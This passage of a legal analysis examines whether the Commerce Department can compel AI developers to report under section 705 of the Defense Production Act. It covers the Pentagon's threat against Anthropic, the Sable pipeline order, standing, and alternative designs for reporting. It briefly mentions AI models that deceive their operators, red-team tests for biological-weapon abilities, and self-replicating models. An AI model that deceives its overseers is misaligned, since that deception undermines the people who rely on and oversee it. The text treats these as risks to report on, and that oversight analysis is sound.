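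The majority's treatment of an older trade law also helps the government. In 1976 the Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a statute that allowed him to "adjust the imports" of a product. In *Learning Resources*, six justices distinguished that decision partly because the statute let the President take whatever action "he deems necessary". The emergency law has no such words, but section 705 has similar wording ("necessary or appropriate, in his discretion").

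Kavanaugh would probably treat the reports as a national security matter, and Alito and Thomas might follow him. Otherwise, he would apply much the same tests as Gorsuch for whether the statute is clear. Under those tests, BIS has a strong case on the statute's wording and a fairly strong one on past practice. BIS is an obvious agency to study an industry, but it is a strange choice for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

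| Justices | Would they apply the doctrine? | Questions about clusters and security | Questions about dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch | yes, if he finds the reports major | probably lawful | probably unlawful |
| Roberts and Barrett | yes, but they may not find the reports major | probably lawful | uncertain |
| Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson | no | probably lawful | uncertain, leaning lawful |
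| Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito | perhaps not, if they see national security | probably lawful | uncertain, leaning lawful |

If these guesses are roughly right, BIS could have won on its ordinary questions with votes from every group. To win on its questions about dangerous abilities, it would have had to persuade at least two of the groups that those questions served national defense.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

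Four days after the tariff decision, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the AI company Anthropic in a much more forceful way. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company until that Friday to agree to remove those limits.

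The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and that the legality of using it would depend on exactly what he demanded. The government regularly uses Title I to have its own orders filled first, including orders for software. Officials have hardly used Title I's allocation power since the Korean War, but its broad wording lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate.

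One possible demand was for the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this would change only the terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service it sells, that it offers nobody a version without them, and that the Act does not clearly let officials order a product a company does not make. Commerce Department regulations partly support Anthropic, because they normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the broad language on allocation favored the government on this question, and he quoted Bullock's view that neither side had "a slam dunk".

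The other possibility, an order to retrain Claude so that it no longer resisted such uses, looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this, especially under the major questions doctrine. He compared it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order in one case. The government would have a firmer basis under Title I than the FBI had, because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders. But the government would also face a free speech objection if a court regards training a model as expression.

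Rozenshtein also thought Biden's use of the Act could help either side. It weakens any argument by an AI company that the Act does not cover AI at all. But he called Title I compulsion "orders of magnitude more coercive" than the reports that Republicans had described as overreach.

The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under other laws, and a divided appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026. The designation did not settle what Title I allows.

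### The order to restart a pipeline

Less than a month later, the administration did use Title I against a state's objections. A pipeline near Santa Barbara, California, had been closed since 2015, when it ruptured and released about 2,500 barrels of oil. Under a 2020 court settlement, it could not reopen without approval from the state fire marshal. Sable Offshore later acquired the pipeline but could not get the approvals it needed.

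In early March 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the President can use the Act to override state law, including environmental permits, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla. On March 13 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Sable to restart the pipeline. The Department of Energy said in *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) that California's policies had left the region and the armed forces dependent on foreign oil. California sued ten days later, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Sable had asked Wright for the order because it was desperate for revenue.

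Judges have disagreed about the order's effect. In April a state judge, Donna Geck, ruled that the order did not require her to lift her injunction against the restart, according to E&E News' *California judge restricts offshore oil company despite Trump administration intervention*. In July a federal judge, Dolly Gee, dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County over permits. She read Title I as a power to prioritize some contracts over others, and Sable had not identified any contracts that would have to wait.

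On August 19 another federal judge, Stephen Wilson, ruled for the administration. He held that the order "pre-empts the enforcement of any state law" that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the onshore pipeline, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. He changed the settlement to replace the fire marshal with a federal regulator, but fined Sable $1.5 million for having violated it. *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) quotes Wilson as finding that the Act "implicitly" gives the President authority to override state law.

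That word could cause trouble on appeal, because a power that Congress gave only by implication is hard to describe as clearly authorized. Gorsuch also counts intrusion on the states as a sign of a major question. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Goldberg that no court had read the Act so broadly before. He expected the appeal to be decided by ordinary statutory interpretation, with no deference to the government after *Loper Bright*. The energy law professor James Coleman had no firm expectation either way.

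California immediately appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In September, *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues* (Fernandez, 2026) reported that Trump had meanwhile extended the Interior Department's powers over energy projects under the Act. In October, environmental groups filed a brief supporting the state's challenge, according to *New legal challenges filed against Sable Offshore Corporation's Santa Barbara County oil* (Orozco, 2026).

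Wilson's ruling would help defend the AI reports only indirectly. A judge who finds that Title I implies a power to set aside state law is unlikely to read section 705 narrowly. A reversal would not necessarily hurt BIS, because it could rest on the fact that Title I does not mention state law, and section 705 does mention reports.

### Which demands are most exposed?

A less coercive demand can be more exposed to the major questions doctrine than a more coercive one. A government order that an AI company must fill before its other orders could cost it far more than a questionnaire, but Congress plainly authorized such orders and officials use them all the time. A standing requirement to report on dangerous abilities costs little, but its purpose is open to dispute and it has no clear precedent.

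This ranking, from least to most exposed, is an inference from the opinions and from Rozenshtein's analysis.

| Demand | Support in the Act | Earlier use | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time industrial-base survey | express, in section 705 | decades of surveys | very low |
| Priority for an order of an existing AI service | express, in Title I | regular | low |
| Standing report on AI models | express for reports, disputed for their purpose | no clear precedent | moderate |
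| Existing model without its contractual limits | broad words about "conditions" | very rare | fairly high |
| Forced redesign or retraining | a definition of "services" | no clear precedent | high |

The January 2024 survey belongs in the first row because of its form, but its red-team questions carried some of the third row's risk. The standing report's main protection is its small cost, and a forced redesign lacks that protection. A forced redesign would also let officials decide what an AI model will and will not do, and one order could affect everyone who uses the model.

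The Sable order only partly fits the second row, although Wright called it a matter of prioritization and allocation. An order that just put the military's oil ahead of other customers' would belong there, but one that also cancels a state's safety rules needs a power that Title I does not mention, so its exposure is closer to that of the last two rows.

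## Who could have sued, and why did nobody?

Only a few large companies could have sued over the AI reports, and none did. They had little to gain from suing, and when BIS invited objections, they asked for easier terms but did not dispute its power to require the reports.

### Who has standing

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs *standing*, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant causes and a court can remedy. A company that must answer BIS's questions clearly has such an injury, because it must either spend time handing over secrets or risk prosecution. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were in this position.

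A trade association can sue on behalf of such a company if the case fits the association's purpose and does not require the member to take part. Courts often require the association to name at least one affected member, so a developer that left the lawsuit to its association might still be named.

Disagreeing with a policy does not give someone standing to challenge it in court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that doctors and medical groups opposed to an abortion drug could not challenge the FDA's rules for it. The Court added that an organization does not gain standing by spending money to oppose a policy. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Court held that several members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a law they had voted against. Nancy Mace could therefore hold a hearing on the AI reports but not sue over them. The Americans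 for Prosperity Foundation could sue for government records it had requested, but it probably could not sue to stop the reports.

To sue, the 20 state attorneys general who objected would have had to show an injury to their states. The states that challenged student-loan cancellation could show one because a loan servicer created by Missouri stood to lose about $44 million a year in fees. The AI reports caused the states no comparable loss. Bullock concluded that any lawsuit would probably have to come from an AI developer required to report.

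### When could a company have sued?

| Period | What the government had done | Could a covered company sue? |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 to January 25, 2024 | Biden had told Commerce to require reports | probably not yet |
| From January 26, 2024 | BIS had sent a compulsory survey | yes |
| September 11, 2024 to January 20, 2025 | BIS had proposed a permanent rule | not over the rule |
| After a final rule | never happened | yes |

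Courts generally review only an agency's final decisions, and BIS could still have changed or dropped its proposal. Once a rule is final, a company does not have to break it before suing. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug makers challenge a labeling rule before the government enforced it, because the dispute was purely legal and the companies otherwise had to choose between an expensive change and the risk of prosecution. AI developers would have faced a similar choice, although complying would have cost them less.

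A company could also refuse to answer and raise its objection when the government tried to enforce the demand, but willful refusal is a crime. An executive who refused on a lawyer's advice could argue that the refusal was not willful, but few would want to risk a criminal trial on that argument.

Neighboring sections of the U.S. Code make compliance even safer. Section 706 allows prosecution for an offense committed while an order was in force, even after the order ends, so a revocation by Biden's successor would not by itself protect a company that had earlier refused to comply. Section 707 protects anyone who complies from damages and penalties, even if a court later declares the order invalid. If Alder, the imaginary developer, had promised an outside testing firm to keep its findings secret, the firm probably could not collect damages from Alder for giving those findings to BIS.

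### What the companies told BIS

Bullock found that none of the leading developers that commented on the proposed reporting rule objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted fewer reports, more time, changes to some definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI went a little further by asking BIS to limit what it collected and how it used the answers, but did not deny that BIS could require them.

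The trade associations took the same approach. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) supported BIS's efforts before asking for a lighter schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones. It expected each report to occupy the teams that run computing infrastructure, build and test models, forecast customers' needs and give legal advice. The Chamber is willing to sue the government, as it did in *Reich* and *Napolitano*, but here it asked BIS to meet with the companies.

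SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, called BIS's expertise "an important factor" in its role under the Defense Production Act. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only records narrowly tailored to national defense. This is close to the challengers' reading of section 705, but SIIA presented it as good data practice rather than a legal limit.

SIIA was willing to raise legal objections with BIS. In April 2024, SIIA (2024) told BIS that another proposed rule appeared to have "at least two legal infirmities", including a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law. That rule concerned cloud companies and their customers, and BIS did not base it on section 705. SIIA made no similar objection in October, which suggests that it either thought the AI reports lawful or did not think the point worth contesting.

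None of this would have prevented a later suit. Courts sometimes refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, but the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had raised this one.

SIIA's comment also suggests that BIS's January 2024 survey asked about benchmark scores, the role of outside evaluators and when a company would pause development or deployment. SIIA thought that asking whether a company had the right safeguards was often more useful than asking whether it would pause. It added that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for release. A company could have called these questions an attempt to tell it how to run a laboratory, but SIIA asked only for more room to explain the answers.

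### Why nobody went to court

Cost partly explains why nobody sued. If the reports cost the industry $1 million a year, each of 15 companies would have spent about $67,000. A lawsuit that reached an appeals court could easily have cost $1 million, enough to pay for 15 years of one company's reports. But if the reports cost the industry $25 million a year, each company would have spent almost $1.7 million, and a lawsuit might have paid for itself.

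The leading developers had also promised to share similar information voluntarily, which Bullock gives as a reason for their mild comments. The promises were unenforceable and let companies decide what to share and when, so compulsory reporting limited that discretion. But a company that had advertised its openness about safety would have looked foolish suing to keep its safety tests from the government.

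The other likely reasons nobody sued are inferences from the companies' interests. Many AI companies want government contracts, and BIS also decides on export licenses, so they had reason to avoid a dispute. The Pentagon's 2026 threat against Anthropic shows how badly a dispute with the government can go. The Republican platform of July 2024 had also promised to repeal Biden's order, so by the time BIS proposed its rule, waiting for the election was cheaper than suing.

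### Would another company have had more reason to sue?

SIIA worried about the burden on start-ups, for which 330 hours a year is a larger share of staff time than for Microsoft. But most start-ups used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so they had nothing to report and therefore no standing. A small company working on biology might have been a better plaintiff under Biden's lower threshold for biological models, but BIS left those models out of the proposed rule.

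Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a more distinctive complaint. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, noted that BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights and how the developer protected them. Open-source projects, however, may have informal contributors in several countries and no clear owner. The center feared that central reporting would discourage people from taking part.

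That describes a loose group of volunteers better than anyone likely to reach the threshold. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest open-weight model of 2024, a little over a third of the threshold, and it can easily say who owns its models. It could have answered the question about protecting weights by saying it had published them. An open-weight developer's real objection would have been that the question implied it should have kept its weights secret.

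Data-center owners had the least to gain from suing. They faced only a few ordinary survey questions, so they would probably have lost. Large developers with red-team results on biological weapons had the best legal case, but they had promised to share such results.

### How a suit by Alder might go

Suppose the proposed reporting rule had become final, and Alder wanted to contest only the questions it received on January 22, 2026 about its red team's work on biological weapons. Alder would answer everything else on time, with a letter saying that it was complying under protest. The judge would then consider only the part of the rule that is hardest to defend.

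In the last week of January, Alder sues the Commerce Department and BIS and asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that would protect it while the case continues. Alder must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an injunction.

The bitcoin miners' 2024 suit shows how a company can prove irreparable harm from a questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas considered three kinds of harm: the cost of answering, the threat of prosecution and the disclosure of business secrets. The government argued that the survey took only 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The judge called the government's estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". He gave the most weight to the cost because, under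 Fifth Circuit precedent, money a company cannot recover usually counts as irreparable harm.

Courts in Washington, D.C. tend to require a more serious loss than courts in Texas do, so Alder should sue in Texas if it is based there. Its best argument in any court is that it would lose secrecy permanently, because a later ruling can't make officials forget what they have read. BIS would answer that it must keep the results confidential, and that Alder has already run the tests and needs only a few hours to send the results.

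If Alder wins, the injunction will probably protect only Alder. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue injunctions protecting everyone a policy affects. Judges may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, but Alder would have that if BIS stopped asking it the disputed questions, even if its competitors still had to answer them. A trade association could seek protection for its members. A class action would be difficult because a class must be too large for its members simply to join the suit, and fifteen companies could probably join.

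Alder could win a broader victory at the end of the case. The Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and many judges read this as a power to cancel a rule for everyone. The *CASA* majority left open whether the Act grants that power, and in 2026 Judge Kernodle used it to cancel FinCEN's rule on house sales. The Act also lets a judge postpone a rule while a case is pending.

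If the judge refuses an injunction, Alder can send the results and continue the case. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), a dispute over tapes that the tax authorities had obtained, the Supreme Court held that a case can continue after the material has been handed over because a judge can still order officials to return or destroy it. The bitcoin miners won a similar remedy in a settlement eight days after they sued. According to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024), officials promised to destroy every answer they had received.

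### Does the risk of a lawsuit matter if the government would win?

Ward, the Pentagon official, thinks it does. He argues that companies have a duty to their shareholders to resist expensive orders, and that uncertain law gives them a reason to try. Even if the government eventually won, it could lose the months or years in which it needed the weapons, and he considers a mobilization delayed by years of litigation a failed one.

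His argument is missing a step, because a lawsuit does not by itself suspend an order. In his imagined case, mobilization has to wait once the contractors' suits survive the government's first attempt to dismiss them. But the contractors would still have to obey the order unless a judge granted an injunction or officials chose to hold off on enforcing it. The argument is even weaker for reports, since a late answer can be useful. A long delay would do some harm, though, because Alder's run lasts only seven weeks and its model could be out of date within a year.

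The contrary view is that a demand works as long as companies obey it, however weak its legal basis. No developer publicly refused the January 2024 survey. In June 2026 the government got much more from Anthropic under export-control law. On June 12, Commerce told the company that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not block just foreign persons at short notice.

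Commerce's legal position was open to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that BIS had said in three published opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that The Next Web (2026) called an "unlikely plaintiff", brought the lawsuit. Legion had lost a product it used, and the AI reports would not have caused anyone that injury. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the order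 had been lawful.

Disputes under the Defense Production Act have often ended without a ruling too. Ward quotes a law firm calling the case law "near non-existent". He treats Truman's seizure of the steel mills as the Act's most famous use, but the government admitted in *Youngstown* that Truman had not relied on the Act, so there is even less case law than Ward suggests. On the other hand, he calls it an open question whether a company is liable for neglecting other customers' orders to fill the government's, but the Fifth Circuit held in 1976 that the Act could excuse McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late because it had put military orders first during the Vietnam War.

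The 2026 rulings on the Sable pipeline add to this small body of law, but they concern Title I, not section 705. BIS can therefore keep sending surveys without a court's approval as long as companies prefer answering to suing. If it ordered a developer to run an expensive new test for biological weapons, the developer would have a much better reason to sue, and BIS would have to defend its weakest claim with hardly any precedent.

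## Could Congress or a narrower order settle the doubt?

Congress could settle what section 705 covers by amending it. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, so Congress has had several recent chances to do this. So far it has renewed the Act without addressing AI test results. The latest renewal expires on December 11, 2026.

### An Act that keeps running out

Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its 2018 renewal lasted until the end of September 2025, when Congress missed the deadline and most of the Act lapsed for about six weeks. The Act had also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991. During the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush therefore imitated some of its provisions by executive order, as Mehra recounts.

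The 2025 lapse ended on November 12, when Trump signed the stopgap spending law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law kept the Act in force until January 30, 2026. In December 2025 Congress used the annual defense bill to extend the Act to September 30, 2026. Trump signed the third extension, part of another stopgap, on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 of that law changes the expiry date in the U.S. Code from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and makes no other change to the Act.

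Government funding runs out on the same day. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) reported on November 30 that Congress would most likely pass another stopgap. The White House had reportedly suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats wanted to stop in February. More funding would not automatically renew the Act, because the September law extended the Act and funded the government in separate divisions. Congress would have to include another extension in the funding bill or pass one separately.

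If the Act lapsed, BIS could still ask questions under section 705 for two more years. But most of the Act's programs would have stopped, so BIS could hardly claim that a new survey helped to administer them. It would have to rely on the sentence about industrial-base studies.

### Does renewal count as approval?

A government lawyer could argue that Congress knew about the AI reports and accepted them by renewing the Act. Courts sometimes presume, as the Supreme Court did in *Lorillard v. Pons* (1978), that Congress knows how courts and officials have interpreted a statute and adopts their interpretation when it re-enacts the statute unchanged. Congress knew about the AI reports because a House subcommittee had held a hearing on them.

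Most of this argument fails because of the dates. The 2018 renewal was still in effect when Biden signed the AI reporting order and when Trump revoked it, so Congress never renewed the Act while the order was in force. By the November 2025 renewal, the order had been gone for almost ten months, so disliking the AI reports gave a member no reason to vote against it.

The renewals are also weak evidence that Congress approved any particular use of the Act. In the September law, the sentence about the Act sits between a food aid program and fees for regulating toxic substances. The same sentence appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from a month earlier. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Most of those members were voting to keep the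 government open. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the government argued that Congress had approved the detention of loyal Japanese Americans by funding the agency that ran the camps. The Supreme Court answered that a general appropriation for the agency did not show that Congress intended to authorize detention.

Congress also had no settled interpretation to adopt. In *Jama v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2005), the Court wanted a judicial consensus so broad that Congress must have known of it and endorsed it. No court had ruled on the AI reports. Kavanaugh had a much better argument of this type in the tariff case, because he could cite the ruling on Nixon's tariff, but six justices were still not persuaded.

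Congress's renewals of the Act are better evidence that it accepted ordinary industry surveys than that it accepted AI reporting. It repeatedly renewed the Act while officials were sending out such surveys, and in 2003 it wrote industrial-base studies into section 705. But a challenger can concede that those surveys are lawful and lose little, because the dispute is about dangerous AI capabilities and reporting with no end date.

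The Act's lapse in 2025 would give a challenger only weak support, because it happened during a government shutdown and Congress revived the Act in the law that ended the shutdown. A challenger might still cite the lapse, since the majority in the eviction case counted it against the CDC that Congress had let the eviction ban expire.

### What the House bill would change

A House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, until September 30, 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February with members of both parties, and the Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to start again in the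 next one.

The bill does not expressly give anyone power over AI test results. It mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of fields that a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology must consider when choosing which technologies to study. The subcommittee, part of the committee that coordinates the Act's use across the government, would analyze how those technologies affect activities essential to national defense, but it could not demand information from companies.

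The maximum fine for refusing to provide information under section 705 would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, and the fine for officials who leak the answers would rise by the same amount. The President could no longer use the section to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning details whose disclosure could seriously harm or embarrass someone. This limit would barely affect questions about model weights, but BIS would have to be careful about asking for test records that include real users' conversations.

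Two smaller edits in the U.S. House of Representatives bill matter more to the AI reports. The first strikes "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705, leaving only "necessary." The second narrows the 2003 sentence from information obtained "in order to" perform industry studies to information "essential" to performing them. BIS could probably still show that it needs to know how a developer protects its weights, but it would have much more trouble showing that quarterly results from biological-weapons tests are essential to an industry study.

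Other parts of the bill would help BIS. The bill would expand the Act's definition of national defense to include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies. An engineered disease could cause such an emergency, so the link between a biological red-team test and national defense would be more direct. BIS could also say that it needed the results for the new subcommittee's analysis of AI, which would be part of administering the Act. The subcommittee could hardly study the "effects" of a technology on defense without considering harmful ones.

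On balance, the bill would probably weaken the case for the AI reports. It would help BIS only indirectly, while removing from section 705 the words the government would quote first. A judge would assume Congress removed them for a reason. The bill would also confine lawsuits over the Act to the D.C. Circuit, so Alder, the imaginary developer, would have to go to the court that decided *Kahn* and *Reich* instead of suing in Texas.

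### What clear authorization would look like

Congress could settle the doubt with one sentence, as it did for industrial-base studies in 2003. The sentence might read, "This authority includes requiring developers of large AI models to report regularly the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, in order to assess risks to national security and public safety."

Each part of that sentence answers an objection that challengers could make today.

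| Objection to the AI reports | Words that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Section 705 serves defense production, not safety | "to assess risks to national security and public safety" |
| A product's dangers are not an industry's capabilities | "the results of tests for dangerous capabilities" |
| Officials have only ever sent single surveys | "report regularly" |
| BIS may not order a company to run a test | none; Congress would have to add "and to conduct such tests" |

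Merely adding "artificial intelligence" to the Act would achieve little, because hardly anyone doubts that BIS may survey the AI industry. The dispute is over what BIS may ask and why. Congress would not have to set the threshold of 10^26 operations itself, because *Loper Bright* allows Congress to leave a definition or technical detail to an agency if it says so in the statute.

A sentence like this should satisfy even Gorsuch, because it would be new and written specifically for this problem. Companies could still raise constitutional objections, such as that the government was forcing them to speak, but the major questions doctrine would no longer help them much.

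Congress could also pass a separate testing law instead of amending the Act. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to submit their models to a testing program at the Energy Department. That goes far beyond a report, but a court would easily find the authority for it in the text. If Congress votes such a bill down, however, challengers can cite the vote against an executive order that does something similar, just as Roberts cited the rejected carbon-trading bills in *West Virginia*.

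### Asking once, or asking less

Without a new law, the safest compulsory design is the one BIS used in January 2024. BIS's survey program is still running. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back additive manufacturing (3D printing). A single AI survey with a fixed list of questions and a final assessment would be similar, and a challenger could not call it permanent supervision.

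But a survey's answers go out of date. If BIS had surveyed Alder in April 2025, it would have learned about the training run planned for September and the red team's findings on older models, but not what the new model could do, because Alder had not trained it yet. BIS could send another survey a year later, with its own stated purpose. If it sent one every quarter, a judge would see that the surveys amounted to the proposed reporting rule.

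BIS could instead keep regular reports but confine them to military and infrastructure risks. It would ask about computing clusters, protection of weights, reliability, and a model's ability to attack defense networks or the power grid. It would drop questions about bias and delete the provision that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. It could also promise to use the answers only to secure a supply of dependable AI, as OpenAI had requested. These changes would remove the most obvious examples of overreach and make the connection to defense much easier to show, though standing reports would still be novel.

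BIS could still ask some of the lost questions in a different form. The Army can't rely on a model that deceives its operators, so BIS could ask about deception as a fault in a military product. Questions about an amateur's ability to make a pathogen at home would be harder to reframe this way. Officials would also have to avoid saying that their real aim was public safety.

### Mehra's three conditions

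Mehra suggested in January 2025 how Trump could replace Biden's order with a lawful one. The new order would have to connect concretely to national defense capabilities, focus on specific, identifiable threats, and tie its measures to tangible defense needs. General worries about technological competition would not be enough.

Mehra's model is the Act's past use for supplies such as rare earth minerals for weapons and protective equipment for frontline workers, where officials could say what was missing and who needed it. Mehra also argues that reporting duties defeat their own purpose, because they slow the American developers whose lead the country depends on. This is more a policy argument than a legal one, and it is weak because the questionnaire takes each company only about 330 hours a year.

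The condition about specific threats is the most restrictive. Officials often send a survey because they do not yet know what the dangers are, so an order limited to known threats will miss the ones the government most needs to hear about. But some threats that looked speculative in 2023 no longer do. Recent models can find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The government could now name that threat precisely in an order requiring developers to report the ability, but it would have more difficulty doing the same for self-replicating models.

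Mehra also expected courts to defer to an order about AI vulnerabilities if it was presented as a response to foreign adversaries, as the Supreme Court deferred to the President's national security judgment in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). In that case, the Court upheld his restrictions on travelers from several countries without applying the major questions doctrine. The comparison is weak because the travel order kept foreigners out, while an AI order would make American companies hand over secrets. It looks even weaker after the tariff decision, in which a President lost despite citing foreign threats.

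### Voluntary access before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that avoids section 705 by compelling no one. According to Arnold & Porter, it gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes the final decision. The agencies also had to create a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew that draft in May, reportedly because he feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

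The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It does not rule out compulsory reports, so a later order could require them under section 705.

A company that does not want to take part can decline, so it has no injury and nothing to challenge. That could change if agencies punished refusal. The law firm notes that the order does not specify the consequences of declining, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. If BIS delayed export licenses for developers that did not share their models, the framework would no longer be voluntary in practice, and a company could ask a court what law authorized the pressure.

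In some ways the government would learn more than it would have from Biden's reports. Officials with access can run their own tests before release instead of reading the developer's account. Under the proposed reporting rule, BIS would have received Alder's red-team results two months after the model went on sale. But the June order does not provide for regular updates on training plans, computing clusters or the security of weights, and a developer with an alarming result can keep it private by not joining.

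Voluntary sharing also depends on legal protection for the companies that share. Arnold & Porter warned that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might expire just as the framework was starting, leaving questions about liability and public records requests. Congress extended that law in the September stopgap, but only to December 11, when the Defense Production Act is also due to expire.

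### Comparing the designs

The risk assessments in this table are inferences from the statute and the cases, because no court has considered any of these designs for AI.

| Design | Legal risk that falls | Legal risk that remains | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time survey | permanent supervision | questions about dangerous abilities | anything that happens after the survey |
| Regular reports on military and infrastructure risks | weak link to national defense | novelty of standing reports | bias, and most dangers to the general public |
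| Order meeting Mehra's conditions | vague or speculative purpose | little, if the threat is well documented | early signs of unfamiliar dangers |
| Voluntary access | nearly all | hidden pressure to take part | everything from developers that decline |

The government could combine two of these options, using voluntary access to study dangerous abilities and a compulsory survey to ask about clusters and weights. The survey would then stay close to the questions BIS has always asked, and the most disputed information would come from companies that had agreed to provide it.

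Officials may use section 705 only where no responsible agency already has adequate data, so BIS would have to check what other agencies hold. If Alder had let the NSA test its model, Alder could tell BIS to ask the NSA for the results. If Alder had refused, BIS would have no voluntary test to rely on and would again have to demand red-team results under a statute that does not mention them.
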